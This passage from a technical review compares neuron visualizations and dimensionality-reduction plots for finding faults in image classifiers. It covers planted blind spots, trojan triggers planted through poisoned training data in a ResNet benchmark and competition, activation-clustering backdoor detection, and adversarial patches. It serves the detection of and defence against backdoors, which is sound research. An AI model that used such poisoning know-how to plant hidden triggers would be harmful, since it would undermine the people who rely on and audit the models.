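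| Program | Found, drawn pictures | False groups, drawn pictures | Found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 |
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 |

PlaneSpot did best in both tests, but its lead over Domino on photographs could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about five points. Even PlaneSpot missed half of the blind spots in photographs. All four programs did worse when a network had several blind spots, which matters because earlier evaluations had mostly planted only one.

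### How much the two dimensions helped

The programs in the table differ in several ways, so PlaneSpot's better results may not be due to reducing the data to two dimensions. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own representation instead of CLIP's, its score on drawn pictures rose from 64% to 80%.

They also ran PlaneSpot on 50 other networks, changing only the dimensionality-reduction step. It found 85% of the blind spots with two dimensions, 86% with four, 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. In two dimensions, replacing scvis with t-SNE gave 86%, and replacing it with PCA gave 70%. Two-dimensional plots distort distances, but they kept enough information for PlaneSpot to find most of these blind spots.

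In a preliminary run on 20 networks, PlaneSpot found 95% of the blind spots when it used the network's confidence along with the two plot coordinates, and 57% when it used the coordinates alone. This suggests that a person reading a plot should also colour the dots by confidence or mark the errors.

Plumb and colleagues did not include the simplest baseline, returning all the errors as one group. This might have worked quite well on drawn pictures for networks with one blind spot. If the blind spot makes up 5% of the images and the network gets 1% of the rest wrong, about 84% of the errors belong to the blind spot, which is enough to pass the test. If it makes up only 2%, the figure is 67%, and the baseline fails. The baseline also fails when a network has two or three blind spots of similar size, because it cannot separate them.

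The way the researchers planted the blind spots may also have made them easier to find. A network that has learned to give the wrong answer for orange striped squares on speckled backgrounds has to represent what sets those images apart, so the images are likely to cluster together. A natural blind spot might exist because the network does not represent a difference, so its images could be scattered among others. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether natural blind spots differ from planted ones. They tried leaving the images out of training instead, but this did not produce the intended blind spots in any of 50 attempts.

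### Reading the plot by eye

In these tests a program did the clustering, but there are some signs that a person looking at the plots could do better. When PlaneSpot missed a blind spot, it had often merged that one with another. Plumb and colleagues looked at the plots for the ten networks where this was most common, and in eight of them they could easily see the blind spots as separate groups, though they knew what they were looking for.

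They also made plots for ordinary classifiers, colouring each dot by the network's confidence in the correct class. They looked for blind spots that other researchers had reported, and many were visible. For example, in the plot for a classifier that detects blond hair, images of blond men formed a separate group with low confidence.

Singla and colleagues found two of the reported faults by working with single units. A network did worse on hogs that were not pink, which the plot showed clearly. It also did worse on tiger cats when the photograph was not a close-up of the face. The plot did not show this, but it did reveal a different weak group, grey tiger cats indoors, and some mislabelled images. These two examples show that a plot can miss a pattern found using a single unit, but they are too few to compare the methods.

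A fault is particularly hard to see when its images are spread over several clusters. One classifier had trouble recognising ties when no person was wearing them. On the plot, cats wearing ties were separate from the other images of ties without people. Someone who noticed only the cats would conclude that the classifier struggled with cats, and might collect the wrong photographs to fix it. Another blind spot, frisbees without dogs or people, looked like a few stray dots instead of a cluster. A third had no clear edge, as confidence in "baseball glove" fell gradually towards a group of photographs taken away from baseball fields and was also low for some nearby photographs that did show a field.

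The description of what a group has in common needs testing, because it comes from the person reading the plot. Plumb and colleagues propose asking people to describe a suspected blind spot, collecting new images that fit the description and measuring the network's accuracy on them. They tried this informally for the tench, a kind of fish. An earlier study had reported that a network relied on the hands of people holding the fish. The plot suggested instead that the network had trouble with underwater photographs, since it did as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands.

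The test used 120 new photographs from Google Images, 40 each of tench held by people, in nets and underwater. The network recognised all 40 held tench, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. If held and underwater tench were equally easy to recognise, there would be only about a 3% chance that all five errors in those two groups would be on underwater tench. This is reasonable evidence for the new description, although the network still recognises most underwater tench. The test also corrected an explanation that had sounded plausible.

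### Tying errors to single units

Barlow looks for units whose activation is related to the classifier's errors. It uses the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units of such networks give clearer pictures. For each class, it picks the 20 units whose activations carry the most information about whether the classifier gets an image right. It then builds a small decision tree that splits the images by whether a unit's activation is above or below a threshold. The investigator looks at the branches with many errors and at pictures of the units that define them.

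A standard ResNet-50 classifier got 30.9% of purse images wrong. Among purse images where a certain unit's activation was below 0.364, the error rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64% of all the errors. Judging from the pictures, the unit seems to respond to buckles.

The rise of 11 percentage points understates the effect, because the classifier was about twice as likely to fail when the buckle unit was weakly active. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and the classifier got about 401 of the images in this class wrong. About 257 of these errors were among the 615 images with low activation, a rate of 42%. The other 144 were among the remaining 685 images, a rate of 21%.

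Singla and colleagues found many patterns like this. The error rate rose by about 25 points for monasteries without greenery, and by 10 points for maillots (a kind of swimsuit) without water. Greenery and water are spurious cues, whereas a buckle is a real part of many purses that the network relies on too much. Barlow cannot distinguish these two kinds of fault, so a person has to.

Each branch describes a group using one to three units, which keeps it readable but limits what it can find. In Plumb and colleagues' preliminary runs on drawn pictures, Barlow found only 7% of the planted blind spots with trees three splits deep, and 48% with trees eleven splits deep. The blind spots in that test combined at least five features, so three splits could seldom isolate one. A path with eleven splits would be very hard for a person to understand. Barlow's low scores don't measure the value of its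 pictures, since the comparison used only the groups of images it returned.

### What people made of the unit pictures

Singla and colleagues tested 1,200 visualizations on 312 crowd workers, who gave 5,971 answers. Each visualization combined the photographs that most activated a unit, heat maps showing where in those photographs the unit was active, and versions of the photographs altered to increase its activation. Workers had to describe the feature in words, then rate how easy this was and how confident they felt.

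For more than 800 of the visualizations, average ratings for both ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. When asked which part helped most, people named the heat maps in 43% of answers, the altered photographs in 18% and both in 32%. Heat maps of real photographs therefore seem more useful than synthetic changes, which fits the earlier finding that people predict a unit's activations better from photographs. But the ratings measure how well people felt they understood a unit, and Colin and colleagues found that people can be most confident about the features they understand least.

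In a second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft imagined that they were about to deploy the adversarially trained network. Each examined two groups of images, using a decision tree, error rates, example images and pictures of the units. All 14 could describe the units for at least one group, and ten could describe them for both, although the researchers had chosen the first group from a set that crowd workers found easy. Some units were hard to describe because they responded to two things, such as sky and wires.

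The practitioners made sensible criticisms. One said that a unit for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector, which should play no part in recognising seat belts. Their most common suggestion was to collect more data. The study did not test whether these suggestions improved the network, and it had no list of known faults to compare the answers with and no group that saw the same errors without the unit pictures. The study shows that practitioners can use such pictures to form ideas, but not that they find more faults with them than they would by browsing the errors.

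### When the network ignores the cue

A unit can look spurious, and even correlate with errors, without affecting the classifier's output. In the purse example, the standard network made the errors, but the unit is in the adversarially trained one. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the units reflect features of the data that the inspected network may not use.

They also found that when the classifier predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time overall and 32% of the time when a unit for dog collars was weakly active. The classifier may have learned to rely on collars. Alternatively, dogs without collars may tend to be photographed from further away than dogs with them, which would lead to more mistakes even if the classifier ignored collars. An investigator could test whether it relies on collars by editing them out of some photographs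 and seeing whether the predictions change.

If the unit belongs to the inspected network's own penultimate layer, part of the check is arithmetic, because each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The picture of the unit does not depend on the weights in that sum. Suppose that the logit for "ridgeback" is 6 higher than the logit for any other breed, and that a collar unit has an activation of 4. If the unit's weight for "ridgeback" is 0.05 higher than its weights for the other breeds, the unit contributes only 0.2 to the lead, and removing it would barely change the lead. If the difference is 2, the unit contributes 8, and without it "ridgeback" would fall 2 behind another breed.

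Singla and colleagues note that removing a highly predictive but spurious feature that a network uses, such as food in photographs of plates, often lowers its accuracy on standard tests. An investigator therefore needs test images that lack the feature, such as photographs of empty plates, to see the benefit of removing it.

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and others introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), groups images by the regions that most affected the network's classification. A program makes a heat map for each image in a class, showing how much each pixel contributed to the class score, and then clusters the heat maps. In the method's best-known result, one cluster showed that a classifier was recognising many photographs of horses by a copyright tag near the edge of the picture.

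The same approach would probably work for Birchfield's white squares, which were always in the same corner. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a dog collar, would be harder to find this way, since the heat maps would highlight different places. Schulz and colleagues add that plots of such groups do not show the classifier's decision boundaries, so readers cannot tell from the plots how close the images in a group are to getting a different label.

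## Finding faults that the available images do not display

An investigator who has no images containing a trojan's trigger cannot start from the errors it causes. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that synthetic images are useful here in a way that dataset images are not. Methods that examine a dataset can describe the network's behaviour only on features the dataset contains, and a trigger can be anything its maker chooses, so the dataset may not contain it.

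For data plots, the argument holds completely in cases like the earlier worked example, where the silent unit left the plots unchanged. Real tampering usually changes other activations a little, so plots of a tampered network might differ slightly from plots of a clean one, but that difference would not show what the trigger looks like.

The argument shows that the investigator needs something from outside the dataset, which could be synthetic images, a second collection of photographs or a list of words. Synthesis may still fail, because the search can find only images that its prior allows, and a person then has to recognise the result.

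### Twelve planted triggers

To measure how often this works, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Because they knew the triggers, they could mark people's answers right or wrong. The table lists each trigger and, in brackets, the wrong label it produces.

| Kind of trigger | Works on any image | Works on one class only |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross) | Green star on a wallet (orangutan), strawberry on a red wolf (goose) |
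| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream) | Jellybeans on a piggy bank (ruler), wood grain on a ladle (capuchin) |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), donut (spoonbill) | None |

The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, a drop few people would find suspicious. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the patch and style triggers fooled the network on 82% to 100% of images and the object triggers on 31% to 43%. The 2023 paper gives a higher figure for the object triggers, at least 50% for all but one.

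### Nine ways of searching

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. Only two of the nine produce neuron visualizations in the strict sense, which are pictures of units inside the network. To choose which units to visualize, they ran validation images through the network and doubled the activation of each penultimate-layer unit in turn. They kept the ten units whose doubling raised the logit of the target class (the wrong label) most on average.

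This rule depends on the dataset that lacks the trigger. If an activation *a* has weight *w* in the logit, doubling the activation adds *wa* to the logit. A unit with an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 therefore adds 0.2. A trigger detector with a weight of 5 adds only 0.05 if its average activation on ordinary photographs is 0.01. The rule would pick the first unit and could easily miss the trigger detector, which the investigator needs to see.

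Casper and colleagues visualized the ten units with Fourier optimization and with a CPPN, a small network that calculates the colour of each pixel from its position. Two more methods applied the same techniques to the logit of the target class.

The remaining five methods look for something that changes the label of a photograph when someone adds it:

- TABOR is an existing program for reconstructing small triggers.
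- An adversarial patch is a small image, optimised pixel by pixel, that makes the network choose the target class wherever it appears on a photograph.
- RFLA-Perturb gets its patches from an image generator by adjusting the generator's internal activations. (RFLA stands for robust feature-level adversaries.)
- RFLA-Gen, one of the new methods, retrains the generator itself.
- SNAFUE, the other new method, first makes synthetic patches. It then searches 265,457 small natural images for those that the network represents most similarly, and keeps the ones that fool it best.

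### What people recognised

In the survey, participants saw ten pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each figure for a kind of trigger is the average over its four trojans.

| Pictures | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
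|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Logit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Logit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Neuron pictures in the strict sense did badly. Participants did no better than guessing with pictures made by Fourier optimisation, and were correct about twice as often as chance with those made using a CPPN. The selection rule may partly explain this. The software also failed on some runs and produced plain grey images, which participants saw if nothing better was available. The network may also recognise a trigger through a pattern across many units, so that no single unit's picture shows it. The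 benchmark can't separate these explanations.

The success of pictures of the logit depended heavily on the technique. For the same logits in the same network, Fourier optimisation gave 12% and the CPPN gave 37%. The CPPN pictures beat every other single method on patches, but the best methods for objects were the three that use realistic images, either from a generator or from a collection of photographs. This makes sense because a strong prior helps if it can represent the trigger.

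Results varied widely between trojans, which the averages don't show. With CPPN pictures of the logit, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji but only 1% identified the strawberry. For the fork, the figures were 98% with RFLA-Perturb and 1% with RFLA-Gen. Guessing would score far above 1%, so those pictures misled nearly everyone, and an investigator who doesn't already know the trigger can't tell such a picture from a good one.

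Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together for this reason. The combined pictures scored 49% and RFLA-Perturb alone scored 47%, a gap too small to support the advice by itself. But the combination avoided the worst failures on patch and object trojans, never scoring below 35% on any of them.

No method worked on styles in general. TABOR scored highest, at 27%, but its pictures resembled random noise, which Casper and colleagues suspect happened to look more like the right answer than like the alternatives. A style has no particular place or shape, so searching for a small pattern to paste on is unsuited to finding one. Wang, Mei and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier programs for reconstructing triggers, which assume a fixed pattern of pixels. They propose using the network's internal representation to constrain the search instead.

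The researchers also gave the multiple-choice test to CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21% for every method, including those that helped people most. This is another reason to be cautious about *VITAL*'s results.

### How the benchmark helped the methods

An investigator outside the benchmark would have a harder job. Every method in the benchmark received the target class, and the methods that use photographs also received the source class where relevant. Someone who only suspects that an ImageNet network has a trojan would have to search 1,000 possible targets, without a list of eight answers to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to create a strong link between trigger and label, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

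The objects are also an imperfect test of the argument from missing data, because forks and sandwiches do appear in ImageNet photographs. Casper and colleagues set their object detector so that about one photograph in 1,500 counted as containing a given object. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would include about 33 with forks. If a fork makes the network answer "cicada" 31% of the time, the network would mislabel about ten of these. Ten photographs of forks would be fairly easy to notice among the images labeled as cicadas, but participants received no list of errors to compare with the synthetic images. The patches and styles fit the argument better, and the methods did worse on both than on objects.

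### The comparison was with heat maps

The tools in the benchmark that need a dataset were attribution maps (saliency maps and similar heat maps), not data plots. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on photographs that already had a trigger patch on them, then compared each heat map with the patch's true position. In one version of the test, most methods did worse than a blank map. In another, which measured correlation on two networks, only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Occlusion covers part of the image and records how much the output changes.

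From this, Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less information, since they worked without any images of the trigger. The comparison is loose because a program scored the heat maps pixel by pixel, while people answered multiple-choice questions about the synthetic images. A heat map that highlighted only part of the patch could score poorly even if a person could easily locate the patch from it. The benchmark offers no evidence on whether a t-SNE or UMAP plot of the triggered photographs would have exposed the trojans.

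### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited others to do better. One challenge was to beat the score of 49% with a new method on the same 12 trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the four entries and records that the first set a new record:

1. Yun and others retrained an image generator, as RFLA-Gen does, and added a penalty for patches that resemble the target class.
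2. Moore and others reconstructed a rough trigger, had CLIP describe it in words, and used a diffusion model to draw a cleaner version from the words and the rough image.
3. Nicolson produced words instead of pictures, using a method called TextCAVs.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow optimised pixels with only weak restraints, which is close to ordinary feature visualization.

Tagade and Rumbelow describe a difficulty with visualizing any logit. The image that most raises the score for "cicada" will probably show cicadas, because the network has learned many natural features of the class, and these can keep a trigger from appearing. They changed their objective to reduce this effect but still saw it in their images. Moore's team penalised resemblance to the target class, much as Yun's did.

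The other challenge was to name four more triggers that Casper and colleagues had kept secret. Entrants could use any method and had no list of options. All four triggers were natural objects. The table shows the guesses.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
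| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and others | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is more impressive than the survey results, because naming an object is harder than picking it from a list, and the secret triggers fooled the network on only 18% to 40% of images. It is good evidence that specialists can find an unknown trigger without a picture of it, at least when they know the target class and the trigger is an everyday object. At least two of the wrong guesses seem to be examples of the problem that Tagade and Rumbelow described, since a barrel resembles a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag.

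The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the suspect network with an untampered one. Nicolson's method makes the comparison explicit. It translates CLIP's representation of a word into a direction v in a layer of the classifier, then computes how sensitive the class's logit z is to that direction:

sensitivity = v · ∂z/∂a

Suppose that the sensitivity of "drum" to "drumstick" is 0.9 in both networks, while its sensitivity to "carrot" is 0.8 in the suspect network and 0.1 in the clean one. "Drumstick" ranks first by sensitivity, but "carrot" ranks first by the difference between the networks, which is 0.7 for "carrot" and 0 for "drumstick". The candidate words came from a language model, so the method needed neither photographs of the trigger nor synthetic images, but it could only find a trigger that was on the list. It also requires a clean network for comparison, which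 an investigator may not have.

Programs can also fail to describe a picture correctly. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), which reports the results from Moore's team, the caption for the sandwich trigger mentions a hamburger and the one for the donut trigger mentions three donuts, but the caption for the apple trigger describes someone holding a blue and green object.

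The competition report by Casper and colleagues says that, across the benchmark and the competition, several methods have helped people find all the patch and object triggers, but style triggers remained hard to find.

### Faults that nobody planted

Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 without planted trojans. They found that adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton, and that adding a young child to a photograph of a tandem bicycle could change the classification to tricycle. SNAFUE can therefore find a fault caused by a combination of features even if the dataset contains those features only separately. The test photographs might, for example, include many cats and many envelopes but few of the two together.

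To see how common such faults are, they tried 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse, with ten natural patches for each pair. About 7% of the patches changed at least half of the photographs to the intended wrong label. Pieces cut from real photographs of the target class did this about 10% of the time. The SNAFUE patches succeeded about two thirds as often, even though the method leaves out patches that the network already associates with the target class.

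The results were much weaker for unrelated classes. In one experiment, the researchers tried to make the network label items of clothing as vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, because a car's vision system that made such mistakes could miss a pedestrian. The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. A synthetic pattern can thus expose a real weakness that ordinary scenes would seldom trigger. Such a weakness matters much more for defending against attackers, who can print the pattern, than for preventing everyday accidents.

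SNAFUE also depends on its pool of images. When Casper and colleagues added the benchmark's four patch triggers to the pool, the method ranked the correct trigger in its top ten for only two of the four trojans.

### When the triggered images are available

Someone who plants a trojan by tampering with the training data leaves evidence in that data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) showed that an investigator who has the training images can often find the tampered ones from how the network represents them. The tampered images were handwritten digits with a small pattern in one corner, each labelled as the next digit up, and stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limits.

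The network gives the same label to a stop sign with a note on it and to a real speed-limit sign, but it recognises the first by the features of a stop sign plus the note, and the second by the features of a speed-limit sign. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer, and it did. In each tampered class they plotted along the layer's first three PCA axes, the altered and genuine examples formed two distinct clusters.

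To find the clusters automatically, they took all the training images that the network assigned to one class, reduced their activations to ten dimensions and divided them into two groups. With 10% of each digit class tampered with, this sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Doing the same with raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than the 90% one would get by calling every image genuine. The method's accuracy therefore depended on using the network's activations. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs.

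The program always produces two groups, even for a clean class, so the investigator still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. A clean class can also have two natural clusters, as Rauber and colleagues' light and dark house numbers did. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** In tampered digit classes, one group held about 15% of the images, the share that they had altered. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%.
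- **Silhouette score.** Tampered classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. For warning signs, the score was 0.09 with or without tampering.
- **Retraining.** They trained a new network without one of the groups, then used it to classify that group. In the tampered class of zeros, it gave 90% of the removed images their original digit and called only 1% of them zeros.

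Retraining worked best but takes the most computation. The overlap in silhouette scores is a reason for caution when relying on a plot, especially because t-SNE can make weakly separated groups look clearly distinct. A person can resolve the uncertainty by looking at the images. Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of one suspicious group labelled as speed limits, which plainly showed stop signs with sticky notes.

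The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly when they merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and added altered fours, fives and sixes. They suggest that the network had to learn to distinguish members of the merged class from the other digits, but not from one another.

Later results were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that altered and genuine images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on networks nobody has tampered with. Silhouette scores did not distinguish sets of clean validation images from sets that also included triggered ones, and many clean sets scored higher. The experiment used only the silhouette test, which was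 not the best of Chen and colleagues' three, but retraining would help little here because there are no tampered training images to leave out.

Casper and colleagues planted their trojans through the training data, so an investigator with that data could in principle have tried clustering to find the triggered images. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested this. An investigator with only a finished network and some clean photographs has no triggered images to cluster, so the methods from the benchmark and the competition apply instead.

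## Studies that use both kinds of picture on the same network

Several research groups have used neuron pictures and data plots on the same network, but they have not compared how well each one exposes a fault. A limited search found no experiment that gave both kinds of picture to the same judges or scored both on the same fault, though one may exist. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant faults in a classifier, as Plumb and colleagues did with blind spots and Casper and colleagues did with trojans. They could then show neuron pictures to one group of people, data plots to another and a plain list of errors to a third, and count how many people in each group identify the fault.

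The closest experiments each use only one kind of picture. Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs, both of which show what a unit responds to, and Bertucci and colleagues compared two ways of arranging thumbnails. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) describes an informal test of data plots alone. It lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP plots to check that a network has learned the right features, and offers a counter-example. The researchers showed coworkers plots of four digit classifiers, three of them more than 90% accurate and one about 70% accurate. The coworkers picked out the bad one about half the time. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so the plots contained some information, but running each classifier on 50 labelled digits would nearly always have identified the bad one.

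### Sorting a unit's images before picturing it

One reason to combine the views is that a single neuron picture can mix several things that the unit responds to, or show only one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used a data plot to separate these things first. For a class such as "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, their program takes all of the roughly 1,300 training images and works as follows:

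1. It records each image's 4,096 activations in the penultimate layer, then reduces them to 50 numbers with PCA and to two with t-SNE.
2. It divides the dots into ten clusters.
3. It averages, pixel by pixel, the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. It starts gradient ascent from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise.

For a hidden unit, it begins with the 1,000 validation images that activate the unit most.

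The starting point matters because a unit's activation can have several peaks. For example, if the activation is the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a climb that starts at (0.6, 0.3) raises only x₁, while one that starts at (0.3, 0.6) raises only x₂. With one start per cluster, the search is more likely to reach both peaks.

The ten pictures for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper, several yellow ones and green peppers on the plant. Those for "grocery store" include rows of produce, a cashier and the shop front seen from the car park. The pictures for "fishing reel" are more useful for diagnosis. Some training photographs of reels also show a fish, and when the search started from one of these, it added more fish instead of reels. A data plot could show that the class contains photographs of fish, but not that fish raise the score for "fishing reel". A search that started from noise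 might have drawn only reels. The fish look like a spurious cue that took both kinds of picture to find, although Nguyen and colleagues did not check how the network classifies photographs of fish without reels.

The method also sometimes failed to draw the kind of image it started from. A search that started from a cluster of stuffed peppers drew whole peppers. The unit may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training images that the search drifts towards them. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both ended in what looks like a yellow dog. The number of different pictures is therefore a poor measure of how many things a unit responds to, and it also depends on how many clusters the investigator chooses.

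The picture for another hidden unit seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. The images that activate the unit most show turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so it may respond to anything underwater. The clusters may instead have mixed different subjects. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other methods, but neither gave a clear answer. They judged the quality of their pictures by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective, and did not test whether people predict a unit's activations better from ten pictures than from one.

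### Both views of the same layers

In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) studied a network that distinguishes two kinds of white blood cell, lymphocytes and neutrophils, with 95% accuracy. For each of its ten convolutional layers, they made a UMAP plot of more than 5,600 cell images and feature visualizations of channels.

The neuron pictures showed blocks of colour and edges in the first layers, then textures and shapes, but they became hard to interpret after the sixth layer. In the plots, one group of neutrophils already stood apart in the first layer, while the two classes were well separated from the seventh layer on. Webb and colleagues suggest that the deeper units respond to the differences between two very similar kinds of cell, and that these differences may not look like anything a person can name.

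This study comes closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of picture, but the researchers judged both by eye instead of scoring them, and UMAP can exaggerate separation. They also took the early separation as a sign that the later layers were probably redundant, but didn't remove any to check.

They then made one neuron picture for each cluster in a plot. A clustering program finds the groups of dots, and each channel gets a weight:

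w = max(0, (m_cluster − m_all)/σ)

Here m_cluster is the channel's median activation within the cluster, m_all is its median over all the images and σ is its standard deviation. The program rescales the vector of weights to length 1 and synthesises an image that raises the channels' activations in those proportions. The image shows what sets the cluster apart from the other images, which the dots alone cannot show. Webb and colleagues present these pictures as a way to make sense of the plot, but did not test whether they help anyone do so.

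### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended the idea to a whole layer of GoogLeNet. They ran a million training images through the network, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and used UMAP to plot them in two dimensions, so each dot represents a patch of an image. They then divided the plot into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. They also labelled each cell with the class whose logit its activations raise most, which they estimated by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it.

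The resulting atlas is a page of small synthetic images. In one middle layer, the images change across the page from animal heads to fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. Patches of sea raise the scores for "starfish" and "sea lion" even though no animal is visible. A plot of dots would show that these patches are close together, but not that water raises the network's scores for sea animals. Pictures of single units might show water, but they wouldn't show which units usually respond together.

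Carter and colleagues used a variant of the atlas to compare pairs of classes. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

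They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted the network to mislabel. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the effect did not come just from covering up the original object. This is good evidence that the atlas can help people find a real fault, even one that hardly any available photograph shows, since few contain both a whale and a baseball.

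It is less clear how much the data plot contributed. When the plot compares two classes, a picture's horizontal position is the difference between its effects on the two logits, and t-SNE only groups similar pictures vertically. An investigator might have found the baseball just as easily in a list of pictures sorted by that difference. Carter and colleagues did not compare the plot with such a list. They say that the method does not find such patches for every pair of classes, that they tested only one network and that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably.

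Atlases are a poor way to judge which of two networks generalises better. Carter and colleagues found that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare because similar features can appear in different places.

### A convincing picture of a false cluster

Combining the two views also lets a mistake in one affect the other. Suppose a cell of an atlas contains two patches with activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), which UMAP has wrongly placed together. Their average is (2, 2), so the program draws an image that activates both units equally, although neither patch does. If the cell instead contains 99 patches with activations (4, 0) and one with (0, 4), the average is (3.96, 0.04) and the image barely reflects the odd patch. Averaging could therefore hide a small blind spot, whereas an ordinary data plot would at least give that patch its own dot.

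The weights that Webb and colleagues used can make a meaningless cluster look significant. The table compares a real group with an accidental split of a continuous group. The first two columns of numbers show how far each channel's median is above the overall median, in standard deviations.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weights after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 2 | 1 | 0.89, 0.45 |
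| Accidental split | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.89, 0.45 |

The differences are a hundred times smaller in the second row, but rescaling hides this, so both clusters get the same picture. A viewer who doubted the gap between two groups of dots might then take the picture as confirmation that the groups are real, even though the program would produce a picture for any group of dots. The investigator can catch this mistake by looking at the differences before rescaling or by checking the groups in the full space.

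Misleading neuron pictures can also cause a viewer to misread the data plot. If two clusters both lead to a picture of a yellow dog, a viewer might conclude that t-SNE had split one group of images in two, when the images show photocopiers and trucks.

How attractive the pictures are can also influence how researchers group the data. Carter and colleagues tried clustering methods instead of a grid. They note that a cluster centre found by a method such as k-means is by definition close to activations that the network produces, while the average of a grid cell may not be. They kept the grid partly because its pictures looked better and were easier to interpret.

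### Grouping before flattening

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) avoid some of these errors by grouping activations in the full space and drawing a graph of the groups. They used 300,000 images and, like Carter and colleagues, recorded GoogLeNet's activations at one random position in each. They sorted these lists of activations by length (the square root of the sum of squares) into 70 overlapping ranges, then clustered them within each range. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph. Because the ranges overlap, two clusters can share patches, and those that do are joined by a line. Each node has a feature visualization of its average, and the viewer can also see photographs and visualizations of individual patches.

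The graphs contain forks and loops, which Rathore and colleagues say standard plots miss. In one fork, a node of 381 patches from classes including "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig" leads to one branch that seems to show animal legs and another that seems to show human faces. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same layer, the patches from this fork were scattered across the whole plot.

To check that the fork was real, Rathore and colleagues took about 86,000 patches from the same region of the full space and plotted them with PCA. The patches from the fork formed separate clusters. This is only weak support for the grouping, because a clustering program had already chosen those patches for being close together. It is also little evidence about whether the groups divide at a fork.

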